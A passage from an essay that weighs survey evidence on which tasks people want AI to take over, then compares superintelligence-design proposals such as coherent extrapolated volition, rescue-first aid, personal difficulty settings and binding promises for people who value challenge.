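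The restraint argument is about a hypothetical superintelligence that is trustworthy and could make everyone rich, so fear for income and distrust of AI shouldn't count in favour of restraint. The wish for control is a form of agency. Of the four reasons, only enjoyment bears directly on love of challenge, and even then the translator may enjoy translating contracts because she finds it soothing.

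In Shao's results, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22). On this partial comparison, enjoyment mattered at least as much as income, which is some support for defenders of restraint. But both links are weak. Based on the squared correlations, enjoyment on its own accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in how tasks ranked, and fear of job loss for about 5 per cent. Workers had also just answered questions about enjoyment and job loss, which may have led them to give both more weight than usual.

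Before rating any tasks, workers described aloud how they imagined using AI, and 28 per cent of them expressed some fear or dislike. Within that group, 45 per cent distrusted the AI's accuracy or abilities, 23 per cent feared for their jobs, and 16.3 per cent said that AI lacked human qualities. This last concern, which included losing the human touch, creative control or the power to decide, was raised by fewer than one in twenty of all the workers. The loss of difficulty was not among the three main concerns.

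Artists and designers were the most reluctant. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks had an average rating above 3. One worker wanted help with anything tedious but "no content creation". Many people take up these jobs for love, so enjoyment probably matters here, though they also have good reason to fear for their income.

The study gives little support to the idea that comfort makes people cling to hard tasks. After adjustment for other characteristics, workers earning over $529,000 rated their wish for automation 0.69 points higher than those earning under $30,000. The ratings didn't rise steadily with income, since people earning between $30,000 and $60,000 were keener than those earning between $86,000 and $165,000. A surgeon or executive may just want to be rid of the paperwork that interrupts an absorbing job. Still, if high earners valued every difficulty at work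 because they were secure, they should have been less willing to automate their tasks.

### What Americans would hand over

Shao's workers came from online work platforms and LinkedIn. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults whom Pew had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Fifty-three per cent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16 per cent expected it to make them better. For problem-solving, 38 per cent expected people to get worse and 29 per cent expected them to improve. About half were very or extremely concerned that people would become less able to do things on their own, while 21 per cent were that concerned that people would miss opportunities because they were reluctant to use AI.

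This is much better evidence that the public worries about what AI will do to people than Soares's conversations with strangers are. But people can fear losing an ability without enjoying its use. A driver may want to remember how to change a tyre and still be glad when somebody else does it.

One woman in her thirties told Pew that obstacles are annoying but that overcoming them is essential to forming character. Her view is close to the restraint argument, but she values difficulty for what it brings, so she isn't expressing a love of challenge as defined here. She also thought that "a sizable portion of humanity" prefers the path of least resistance. She worries that other people don't share her attitude, so she is hardly projecting it onto them.

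Sixty per cent of people in the survey would let AI assist a little with daily tasks, 13 per cent would let it assist a lot, and 27 per cent wanted no assistance. Two-thirds thought AI should have at least a small role in developing new medicines. But 60 per cent wanted it to have no role in governing the country, 66 per cent no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73 per cent no role in advising people about their faith in God.

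These preferences don't match how difficult the tasks are. Developing a drug is far harder than choosing whom to go to dinner with, but people would sooner let a machine help with the drug. They seem to want to keep decisions that are personal or that give someone power over others, which fits a wish for agency much better than a love of challenge. Sixty-one per cent also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. On developing medicines, 85 per cent of people with postgraduate degrees supported a role for AI, compared with 52 per cent of those with no more than a high school education. The people most likely to have interesting research jobs were therefore the most willing to give AI a role in research.

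*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a larger survey from the company that makes the AI system Claude. In late 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 people in the United States to choose their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer was the most common choice, at 48 per cent, and 23 per cent chose making life easier in general. Few people who wanted to leave the problem to human researchers would choose curing diseases as a hope for AI, though the survey didn't ask whether humans should do any of the work.

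The same people were much less willing to have AI in their own jobs. For most of the 14 kinds of work on the list, a majority wanted no AI involvement. They accepted it more readily where they thought it was more competent, which suggests that doubts about its competence explain part of their reluctance. Such doubts may also explain why Shao's workers, who had to assume that the AI could do the whole task, were more receptive. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so the wording of the question may not be the main reason.

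In Anthropic's survey, 56 per cent worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. About a fifth of them said that losing access to AI tomorrow would seriously disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of everyone else. Perhaps people who avoid AI do so because they fear dependence, or perhaps they mainly fear it for others. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. There, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, but only 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves.

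### A magic wand for Claude users

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, and Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. One question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, which is unusually close to asking what they would want from a superintelligence. But these people already liked AI enough to use it, and had volunteered to discuss it with a product of the company that was studying them. Claude also sorted their answers into categories.

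The largest group, 18.8 per cent, wanted AI to take over routine work so that they could do more demanding or valuable work. Another 11.1 per cent mainly wanted free time, and 9.4 per cent hoped for solutions to large problems such as disease and poverty. The words "for you" in the question probably lowered the last figure. When the interviewer asked people why they wanted to be more productive, many said they wanted time with their families. A freelancer in Japan hoped to use less brain power on clients' problems and read more books. Asking people only whether they like effort would miss this combination of wanting relief at work and something more absorbing at home.

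The table lists the Claude users' concerns about AI beside those of Shao's workers, sorted by the four motives. The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first column covers only workers who expressed a concern, while the second covers all the Claude users, who could each raise several.

| Motive | US workers with a concern | Claude users |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for income | Losing their jobs, 23% | Jobs and the economy, 22.3% |
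| Distrust of AI | Accuracy and ability, 45% | Unreliability, 26.7% |
| Wish for control | Part of "human qualities", 16.3% | Autonomy and agency, 21.9% |
| Enjoyment of the task | No separate figure | Part of "meaning and creativity", 11.7% |

Distrust comes first in both columns, and a trustworthy superintelligence would remove it. Enjoyment is the hardest to find, partly because neither study gave it a separate category. "Meaning and creativity" covers both people who fear that AI will take away their purpose and people who love creative work. A user in Colombia who had been known as an excellent writer in Spanish asked why anyone should waste time writing when they could use AI. This fits Yudkowsky's view that an easy way around a challenge spoils it, though the writer may have missed the recognition more than the difficulty.

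### Evidence from poorer countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, but Anthropic also interviewed about 2,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 5,000 in South Asia, compared with 23,000 in North America. Users in poorer regions were more likely to want AI to help them start a business, and those in Central and South Asia were more likely to want help with learning. Users in poorer regions also worried less about AI, with 18 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa having no concerns, compared with 8 per cent in North America. Users in Africa and South Asia mentioned loss of meaning less often than those in East Asia, where 13 per cent did.

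Starting a business and learning are hardly requests for an easy life, so a critic may be too quick to take these answers as a sign that loss of meaning is a worry for people who already have enough. Two entrepreneurs in countries much poorer than the United States wanted nearly opposite things. One, in Nigeria, had no savings and hoped AI would help them escape poverty, but added, "It still depends on me." The other, in Honduras, imagined relaxing while AI did the work and built the wealth.

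A later survey makes the comparison between rich and poor countries less clear. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers about 9,700 regular Claude users, of whom only 12 per cent were women and about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics. In the survey, people in lower-income countries were more worried about losing their jobs, whereas the interviews found less concern about jobs and the economy in poorer regions. This may be because the survey asked people to estimate the chance of losing a job, while the interviews left them to raise the subject themselves. Neither study covers people in those countries who have no internet connection or Claude account.

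The survey also asked people what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful, to have a career that still mattered, or to see new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped that AI would do the tedious work and give them more free time. Since both groups were majorities, at least some people must have wanted both. A superintelligence that did everything would serve those people as poorly as one that left them the tedious work.

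### The question still to ask

There seems to be no survey of whether people would want a trustworthy superintelligence to solve all major problems. The closest is the *Superintelligence survey*, an online questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI. It accompanied a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders. The question "Do you want superintelligence?" comes just after a mention of the fear that such machines might end up controlling us. Someone who answers no may be afraid of the machine or may dislike the life it would provide. The 14,866 people who had responded were volunteers.

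The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a later survey in which two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone could believe that and still be overjoyed by a safe superintelligence.

A better survey would ask respondents to imagine that an AI has worked faultlessly for many years, that everyone is guaranteed a good income, and that people can overrule the AI. It would then describe a problem, such as a disease that human researchers would take twenty years to cure, and state how many people would die in the meantime. Respondents could choose to have the AI cure the disease now, to have it help researchers only when they asked, or to leave the work to humans. The survey would repeat the question for problems where delay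 would kill nobody, such as a proof in mathematics, a quarrel between neighbours or the choice of a career. If it asked only about the disease, nearly everyone might choose the cure, and we wouldn't learn what they want AI to do in the rest of life.

Researchers could measure the four motives separately by offering the guarantees to a random subset of respondents. To take invented figures, 70 per cent might leave the mathematical proof to humans with no guarantees, 60 per cent with a guaranteed income, 35 per cent if the AI were also reliable, and 15 per cent if people could also overrule it. Only the last 15 per cent could be acting from love of challenge, and some of them might instead want to be needed or doubt the guarantees. The researchers would have to ask them why. They would also have to try the guarantees in different combinations, since people who can overrule an AI may care less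 about its reliability.

The survey should also ask separately what people want for themselves and what they want for everyone. A reader of the LessWrong post *My hobby running deranged surveys* suggested that people might like the option of becoming much smarter without thinking the world would be better if everyone had it. A mathematician might want to find a proof herself but be happy for others to look it up. A tired parent might want AI to solve every problem at home but worry about children who never had to solve one. Asking only about "humanity" would invite both to guess what other people want, which is what the survey is meant to find out.

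## Proposals that do not depend on everyone liking challenge

Such a survey might find that most people want relief and only a minority want hard problems. Defenders of restraint could then no longer claim to speak for humanity, but they could still propose ways of building a superintelligence that leave hard problems for the people who want them. Their proposals differ mainly in who decides how much help people get.

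### A procedure in place of an author

An AI that acts on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Under this proposal, Yudkowsky's essays on fun are only a forecast of what people would want. If the forecast is wrong, the AI would still follow humanity's extrapolated wishes rather than his predictions.

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) defends this approach against people who ask why a small group should control everyone's fate. He agrees that no such group should directly decide how the future goes, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals permanently two thousand years ago. He argues that the developers of a powerful AI should remove the immediate danger and then let a process that allows for moral growth determine how the future goes. He guesses that it would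 make little or no difference whether the AI extrapolated his own wishes or everybody's, perhaps because his own wish would be to consult everybody.

A reader of Soares's post replied that no neutral procedure exists, because people's values can settle in many places depending on how they reflect, and our standards for calling one procedure better than another are themselves preferences. The reader thought the result would partly reflect the preferences of whoever chose the procedure, but didn't consider this a disaster.

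Yudkowsky tries to limit programmers' influence over the future. Under his proposal, they may switch off an AI whose plans appal them, but they may not steer it, and they should try at most three definitions of what humanity wants. He equates three tries with 1.6 bits of influence, since one bit is a yes-or-no choice and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6. But that figure covers only the choice among the three definitions. If people who prize hard thinking wrote all three, switching between them might not remove the bias.

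### How CEV would handle a divided population

CEV considers how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky writes that a weak, "muddled" preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He uses "muddled" to mean self-contradictory, like the wishes of someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. He also thinks it should take more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow future than to rule one out.

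He gives no formula, but a rough one shows how the rules might work. Each side's score is the percentage of people on that side, multiplied by the strength of their wish, from 1 to 5, and by its clarity, from 0 to 1. The 60 per cent might then score 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30, while the 10 per cent might score 10 × 5 × 1 = 50, so the smaller group wins.

In an example where all the figures are invented, 70 per cent of a population mildly prefer relief and 30 per cent strongly want real problems left to them. The first group scores 70 × 2 × 0.8 = 112 and the second 30 × 4 × 1 = 120. Everybody wants the disease cured, which scores 100 × 5 × 1 = 500. Most lovers of challenge don't mind if their neighbours get help, but 5 per cent of the population do, which scores 5 × 4 × 1 = 20. The table counts opposition double, because blocking should be easier than agreeing.

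| Proposal | Support | Opposition, doubled | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cures the disease | 500 | 0 | +500 |
| The AI solves every other problem for everyone | 112 | 240 | −128 |
| The AI stops everyone from getting help with other problems | 120 | 224 | −104 |
| The AI helps those who ask | 112 | 40 | +72 |

The cure goes ahead, and neither side can impose its way of life on the other. Help on request has a balance of +72, but whether that is enough depends on the threshold the programmers set. If they set it at 100, the AI would cure the disease and then do nothing more. The 30 per cent would get most of what they wanted without persuading anyone, and the 70 per cent would lose because inaction is the default.

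But their victory might not last, because an AI that does nothing wouldn't stop people from building helpful machines of their own. The 70 per cent would have every reason to do so. Lovers of challenge would then need the AI to forbid those machines. The rule that prevention takes less agreement wouldn't help them much, because it applies only to narrow ranges of possible futures, and futures with helpful machines are a very broad range.

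A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that the AI should leave a matter alone where people's wishes don't agree. If nearly everyone wants not to die but people differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the deaths and not interfere with the toppings. This rule suits challenge well if the difficulty of one person's life doesn't affect anyone else's. But if Yudkowsky is right that an available way around a challenge spoils it, leaving the matter alone lets people who want an easier way spoil the challenge for those who don't.

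Arbital also argues that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence. Lovers of challenge can't use this argument as it stands, since other people would gain a good deal from relief. A rule that gives more weight to strong feelings can also favour fanatics. In the rough formula, 3 per cent of people who cared ten times as much as the present 30 per cent would block relief just as well, if the scale allowed it.

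CEV's initial design gives the minority no firm guarantee of a right to a difficult life either. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demoted his rules on agreement to possible features of a good society, because if an AI started with a rule of compromise, it might never be possible to agree to drop it. He wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. He also accepted that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, and that programmers who rigged the procedure to prevent this would be taking over the world themselves.

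### Would a wiser humanity love problems?

CEV is based on what improved versions of people would want, and the improvements may create a love of challenge that those people didn't have before. Arbital describes these versions as knowing everything the AI knows and thinking as fast as it does. Hyman Rosen, the retired commenter, was happy with films and video games, but a version of him who thought a million times faster might get through every film ever made within a day and then ask for something harder, as Yudkowsky's early theory of fun would predict.

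Some idealising is hard to object to. In one case from *On the limits of idealized values*, a boulder has trapped a man called Ernesto, who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really doesn't want to, but if he could reflect calmly, he would want himself to do it. A friend who respected only Ernesto's present wish would let him die. Calm reflection would help Ernesto pursue something he already cares about, but it's less clear that the faster Rosen would be pursuing anything the real Rosen cares about.

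Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. According to what Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts, your good is whatever a fully informed version of you would want you to pursue. Defenders of CEV can therefore reply that the AI should ask the faster Rosen what he wants for the real Rosen, not what he wants for himself, and that he might well recommend films.

Rosati doubts that such an adviser has authority over us. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, she thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and someone who has absorbed every possible life may care about very different things. She also argues that there may be no single point of view from which to compare all those lives. A version of Rosen who had lived as a monk might advise him differently from one who had lived as a mountaineer, and choosing between them would require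 a third version.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses Rosati's further objection that these accounts identify people with their current motives, although people may have ideals that conflict with those motives. He replies that a person's ideals can count among their motives. CEV similarly asks what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. That may be fair to someone who wishes he were more studious, but it gives no reason to turn someone without that wish into a scholar.

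Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), he says that the limits these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". An adviser who never gets tired and can solve any crossword at a glance may not understand what an evening on the sofa is worth or why people enjoy crosswords. The bias could therefore favour either side, which makes CEV's answer harder to trust but doesn't strengthen the case for challenge.

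Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why people who think our preferences create value should want to improve those preferences first. We put a good battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Fred's diamond is like the ordinary time. It is in box B whatever he believes, so telling him more helps him get what he wants. A tired peasant who expects to enjoy idleness forever may also be wrong about a fact, namely how he will feel in two months. But Rosen has been retired for four years and knows what it is like. If he prefers it, thinking faster may only replace his preference with another.

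Enoch and Sobel continued this argument. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that philosophers who base values on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses, and instead privilege some of them. CEV's programmers would have to decide which to privilege. They could check how much that decision matters by working out what people would want if they knew more, and then what they would want if they also thought faster. If knowledge alone raised the share who wanted hard problems from 30 to 35 per cent, and adding speed raised it to 80 per cent, most of the increase would come from the speed.

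Yudkowsky partly anticipated this problem. The harder an extrapolated wish would be to explain to the person as they are now, the less weight he gives it, and he discounts positive commands more than warnings. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he writes, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying it. By the same reasoning, the AI would have no mandate to impose hard problems on Rosen, but it would have a reason to keep some available. We have a similar reason, because abundance may spread the taste for difficulty.

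### Rescue first

Patients wouldn't have to wait for philosophers to agree about ideal advisers if the AI cured the disease first. Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that humanity would want CEV to give "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. He also expected people's extrapolated wishes to agree most where the need was most obvious. The AI wouldn't have to predict any one person accurately. It might predict with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would support a measure, even if it couldn't reliably predict how a particular person would vote.

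Soares also puts safety before any lasting decisions, but he doesn't value delay for its own sake and would prefer a short period of reflection if that were enough.

Yudkowsky's test for what a rescue should include is whether we want only the result. We want a cure for cancer, for example, and have no reason to prolong the search. He imagines someone who has worked on a cure for twenty years, making friends and learning new skills, when an alien superintelligence offers one for thirty dollars. He says they should take it, because one patient's suffering outweighs any fun they could have in solving the problem. Other activities are worthwhile while they last. A runner wants to race against real people, with a real chance of losing, and would gain nothing if a machine ended the race and handed her the medal.

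This proposal does not depend on how many people love challenge, and it answers the most serious accusation against the restraint argument, that it would let people die to keep others entertained. It still has a drawback, because ending disease would leave the night nurse with fewer people who need her, but few defenders would refuse a cure for that reason.

Beyond curing disease, people disagree about what humanity needs rescuing from. Yudkowsky wants to end ageing, while others think that a life needs a natural end. Many Deaf people regard deafness as the basis of a language and a culture, though many hearing people would class it as a disease. A widower's grief hurts far more than a sprained ankle, but he might be horrified if a machine removed it. Asking whether someone wants the result or the journey doesn't settle these cases, because people disagree about whether the result is desirable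 at all.

A reader of *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* proposed solving every problem above some threshold of importance and keeping the ones people enjoy. The outcome depends on whether the threshold moves. Suppose five problems cause 100, 50, 20, 5 and 1 units of suffering a year. A fixed threshold of 10 removes only the first three. But if the worst remaining problem always seems to warrant rescue, the AI will eventually remove all five. People who no longer fear smallpox take hay fever more seriously, so a rescue that everyone supported at the start could gradually lead to a society like the Culture.

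The AI could avoid many of these disputes by offering treatment for aging and letting people refuse it. This fails for people who can't make the choice, as Yudkowsky noticed when considering Alzheimer's disease. If the AI followed only the wishes it could extrapolate from a badly damaged mind, it might find no wish for what the rest of us would call rescue. He expected most people to want to help anyway, but he wouldn't build his own answer into the design.

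Refusal also doesn't help when the problem is between people. Suppose two brothers quarrel over their father's farm, and one wants the AI to settle it while the other thinks they should work it out themselves. If the AI steps in, the second brother loses the chance to make peace without help, and if it doesn't, the first has to live with the quarrel. Another commenter on Soares's essay expected some such differences to be irreconcilable. Even after the rescue had removed the deadliest problems, the AI would still need some rule for quarrels like this one.

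### A difficulty setting for each person

Another reader of the same essay suggested that a superintelligence should think like a game developer. It would learn what each person hopes to achieve and how much effort would leave them satisfied, then arrange the world so that this much effort is enough to succeed. A woman who loves mountains would get a hard climb and her husband, who hates them, would get a cable car, without either having to change the other's mind.

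Bernard Suits's account of games explains how people can have challenges that nothing forces on them. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he describes four parts of playing a game. A golfer has a goal that makes sense apart from the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. She may use only certain means, such as clubs. The rules forbid better means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. She accepts these rules because they make the game possible. This kind of difficulty doesn't depend on scarcity, so golf could stay as hard as it is now even if a superintelligence met every real need.

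The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops a related idea in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He thinks that if machines could do everything, both our work and much of our leisure could lose their point. Someone who jogs only to stay healthy would have no reason to jog if a pill did the same for her. One of his answers is artificial purpose, a goal that people take on to have something to strive for. If her goal is to run a marathon on her own legs, no machine can achieve it for her, because the effort is part of the goal.

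Bostrom also discusses purposes that people can give one another. Suppose your friend wants a song that you wrote without help. Even a machine that could write a better song couldn't provide that, so if you don't write it, your friend goes without. This meets the definition of being needed. Yudkowsky's complaint about little roles that any Mind could fill better doesn't apply, since no Mind could fill this one. But the purpose depends on friends still caring where songs come from, and some people will find it a poor substitute for nursing a sick child.

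### When help is always there

Yudkowsky doubts that difficulty that people choose would last long. He imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games instead. The games have hard parts, so programmers write software that takes over when a player gets stuck or bored. Since some programmers are then removing the difficulty that others added, it would take less effort to make the games easy from the start. The logical end is a player staring forever at a victory screen.

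Chess is a good test of this worry because computers have long been able to help players. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat anyone alive. Millions of people still play, and most of them don't feel that computers have made their victories worthless. They want to win by their own moves, as Suits would expect. But they need everyone to accept the rules against computer help. In correspondence chess, where the international federation permits such help, nearly all games between top players end in draws.

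Chess was never useful, so people lose nothing they needed when a machine plays it better. But if a cure for a disease already exists, a researcher can still choose to find it herself, and she will know that no patient is waiting for her. Chosen difficulty can therefore satisfy people who love challenge for its own sake, but it does much less for people who want their effort to matter.

Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits himself imagines an outcome much like the one critics of the restraint argument fear. Some people in utopia can't bear the thought that they are only playing games. They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses built by hand are worth more than houses made by computers, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. They come to describe the computers as enemies of humanity and finally ban them. After a while, everyone believes that carpentry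 and science are necessary for survival.

The commenter who asked Yudkowsky for a place in the Culture would stop this at the first step by telling people who can't bear that an easier life exists elsewhere to modify themselves. This is persuasive as a rule about who may coerce whom, but as advice it is more demanding than it seems. A woman who wants her work to matter wants more than the feeling that it does. If she edits her mind until golf satisfies her, she has given up what she wanted, and she could just as reasonably tell the commenter to edit his mind until he enjoys hard work.

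A calculation can show how strong the case for removing help from everyone would have to be. Suppose that 30 per cent of people love challenge and get value *v* from it when no help is available, and that available help destroys a fraction *f* of this value. The other 70 per cent get value *r* from the help. If we simply add up gains and losses, removing the help does more good than harm only if

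0.3*fv* > 0.7*r*, which is the same as *v*/*r* > 7/(3*f*).

If help ruins challenge completely (*f* = 1), people who love challenge must care about it more than 2.3 times as much as other people care about relief. That threshold rises to 4.7 times if help destroys half the value of challenge, and to 23 times if it destroys a tenth. Judging by the chess players, *f* is small for games. For work that people do because others depend on it, *f* may be close to 1, but help with that work is also worth most to those others, so *r* will be large too.

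### Separate communities and binding promises

Lovers of challenge could move somewhere without a superintelligence and let everyone else keep theirs. A commenter on Soares's post thought much moral conflict could be resolved this way, because people's ordinary preferences are mostly about their own lives and the universe has plenty of room. The Old Order Amish of North America already live somewhat like this. They refuse cars and mains electricity while their neighbours use both. Most of them will still go to a modern hospital, which is close to the idea of rescuing people first and leaving the rest to them. Most of their children choose to join the church as adults, although an easier life is available nearby.

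The Amish follow their rules for religious reasons and don't seek difficulty for its own sake, so a colony of people who enjoy hard problems might be less stable. Distance also may not satisfy Yudkowsky. If a colonist's daughter falls ill and a cure is one call away, her father must either make the call, which means the colony's doctors were never really needed, or refuse and risk her life for an ideal she may not share.

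A binding promise would let people stay where they are. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Similarly, a mathematician could ask the AI to refuse her any help with a proof for ten years, even if she begged. Her neighbours could still get help, but whether she got the proof would depend on her own effort. The AI would have to judge whether her begging in the sixth year was weakness or a real change of mind, but she could reduce that problem by starting with a six-month promise.

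Her promise still wouldn't make anyone need her proof, since others could ask the AI for one. For people to be needed again, a whole group would have to make a binding agreement. If two hundred villagers agreed that no machine would cook, teach or mend roofs for them, the roofer would matter again, because his neighbours' roofs would leak without him. They could still let machines treat illness, so that nobody died because of the agreement.

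The village would soon have children who had promised nothing. If they may leave at eighteen, they can escape any difficulty in the village, which by Yudkowsky's reasoning would weaken its challenges for those who stay. If they may not leave, their parents have done to them what critics accuse the restraint argument of doing to humanity. Yudkowsky refused to make individual choice the starting rule partly because of questions like this. Somebody has to decide how one person's choices may affect another's. An AI that began with separate individual wishes could never revise that decision, but one that began by consulting everybody could still give each person control of their own life later. The villagers couldn't decide alone whether their children may leave, because the decision also affects the children and the outsiders who would take them in.
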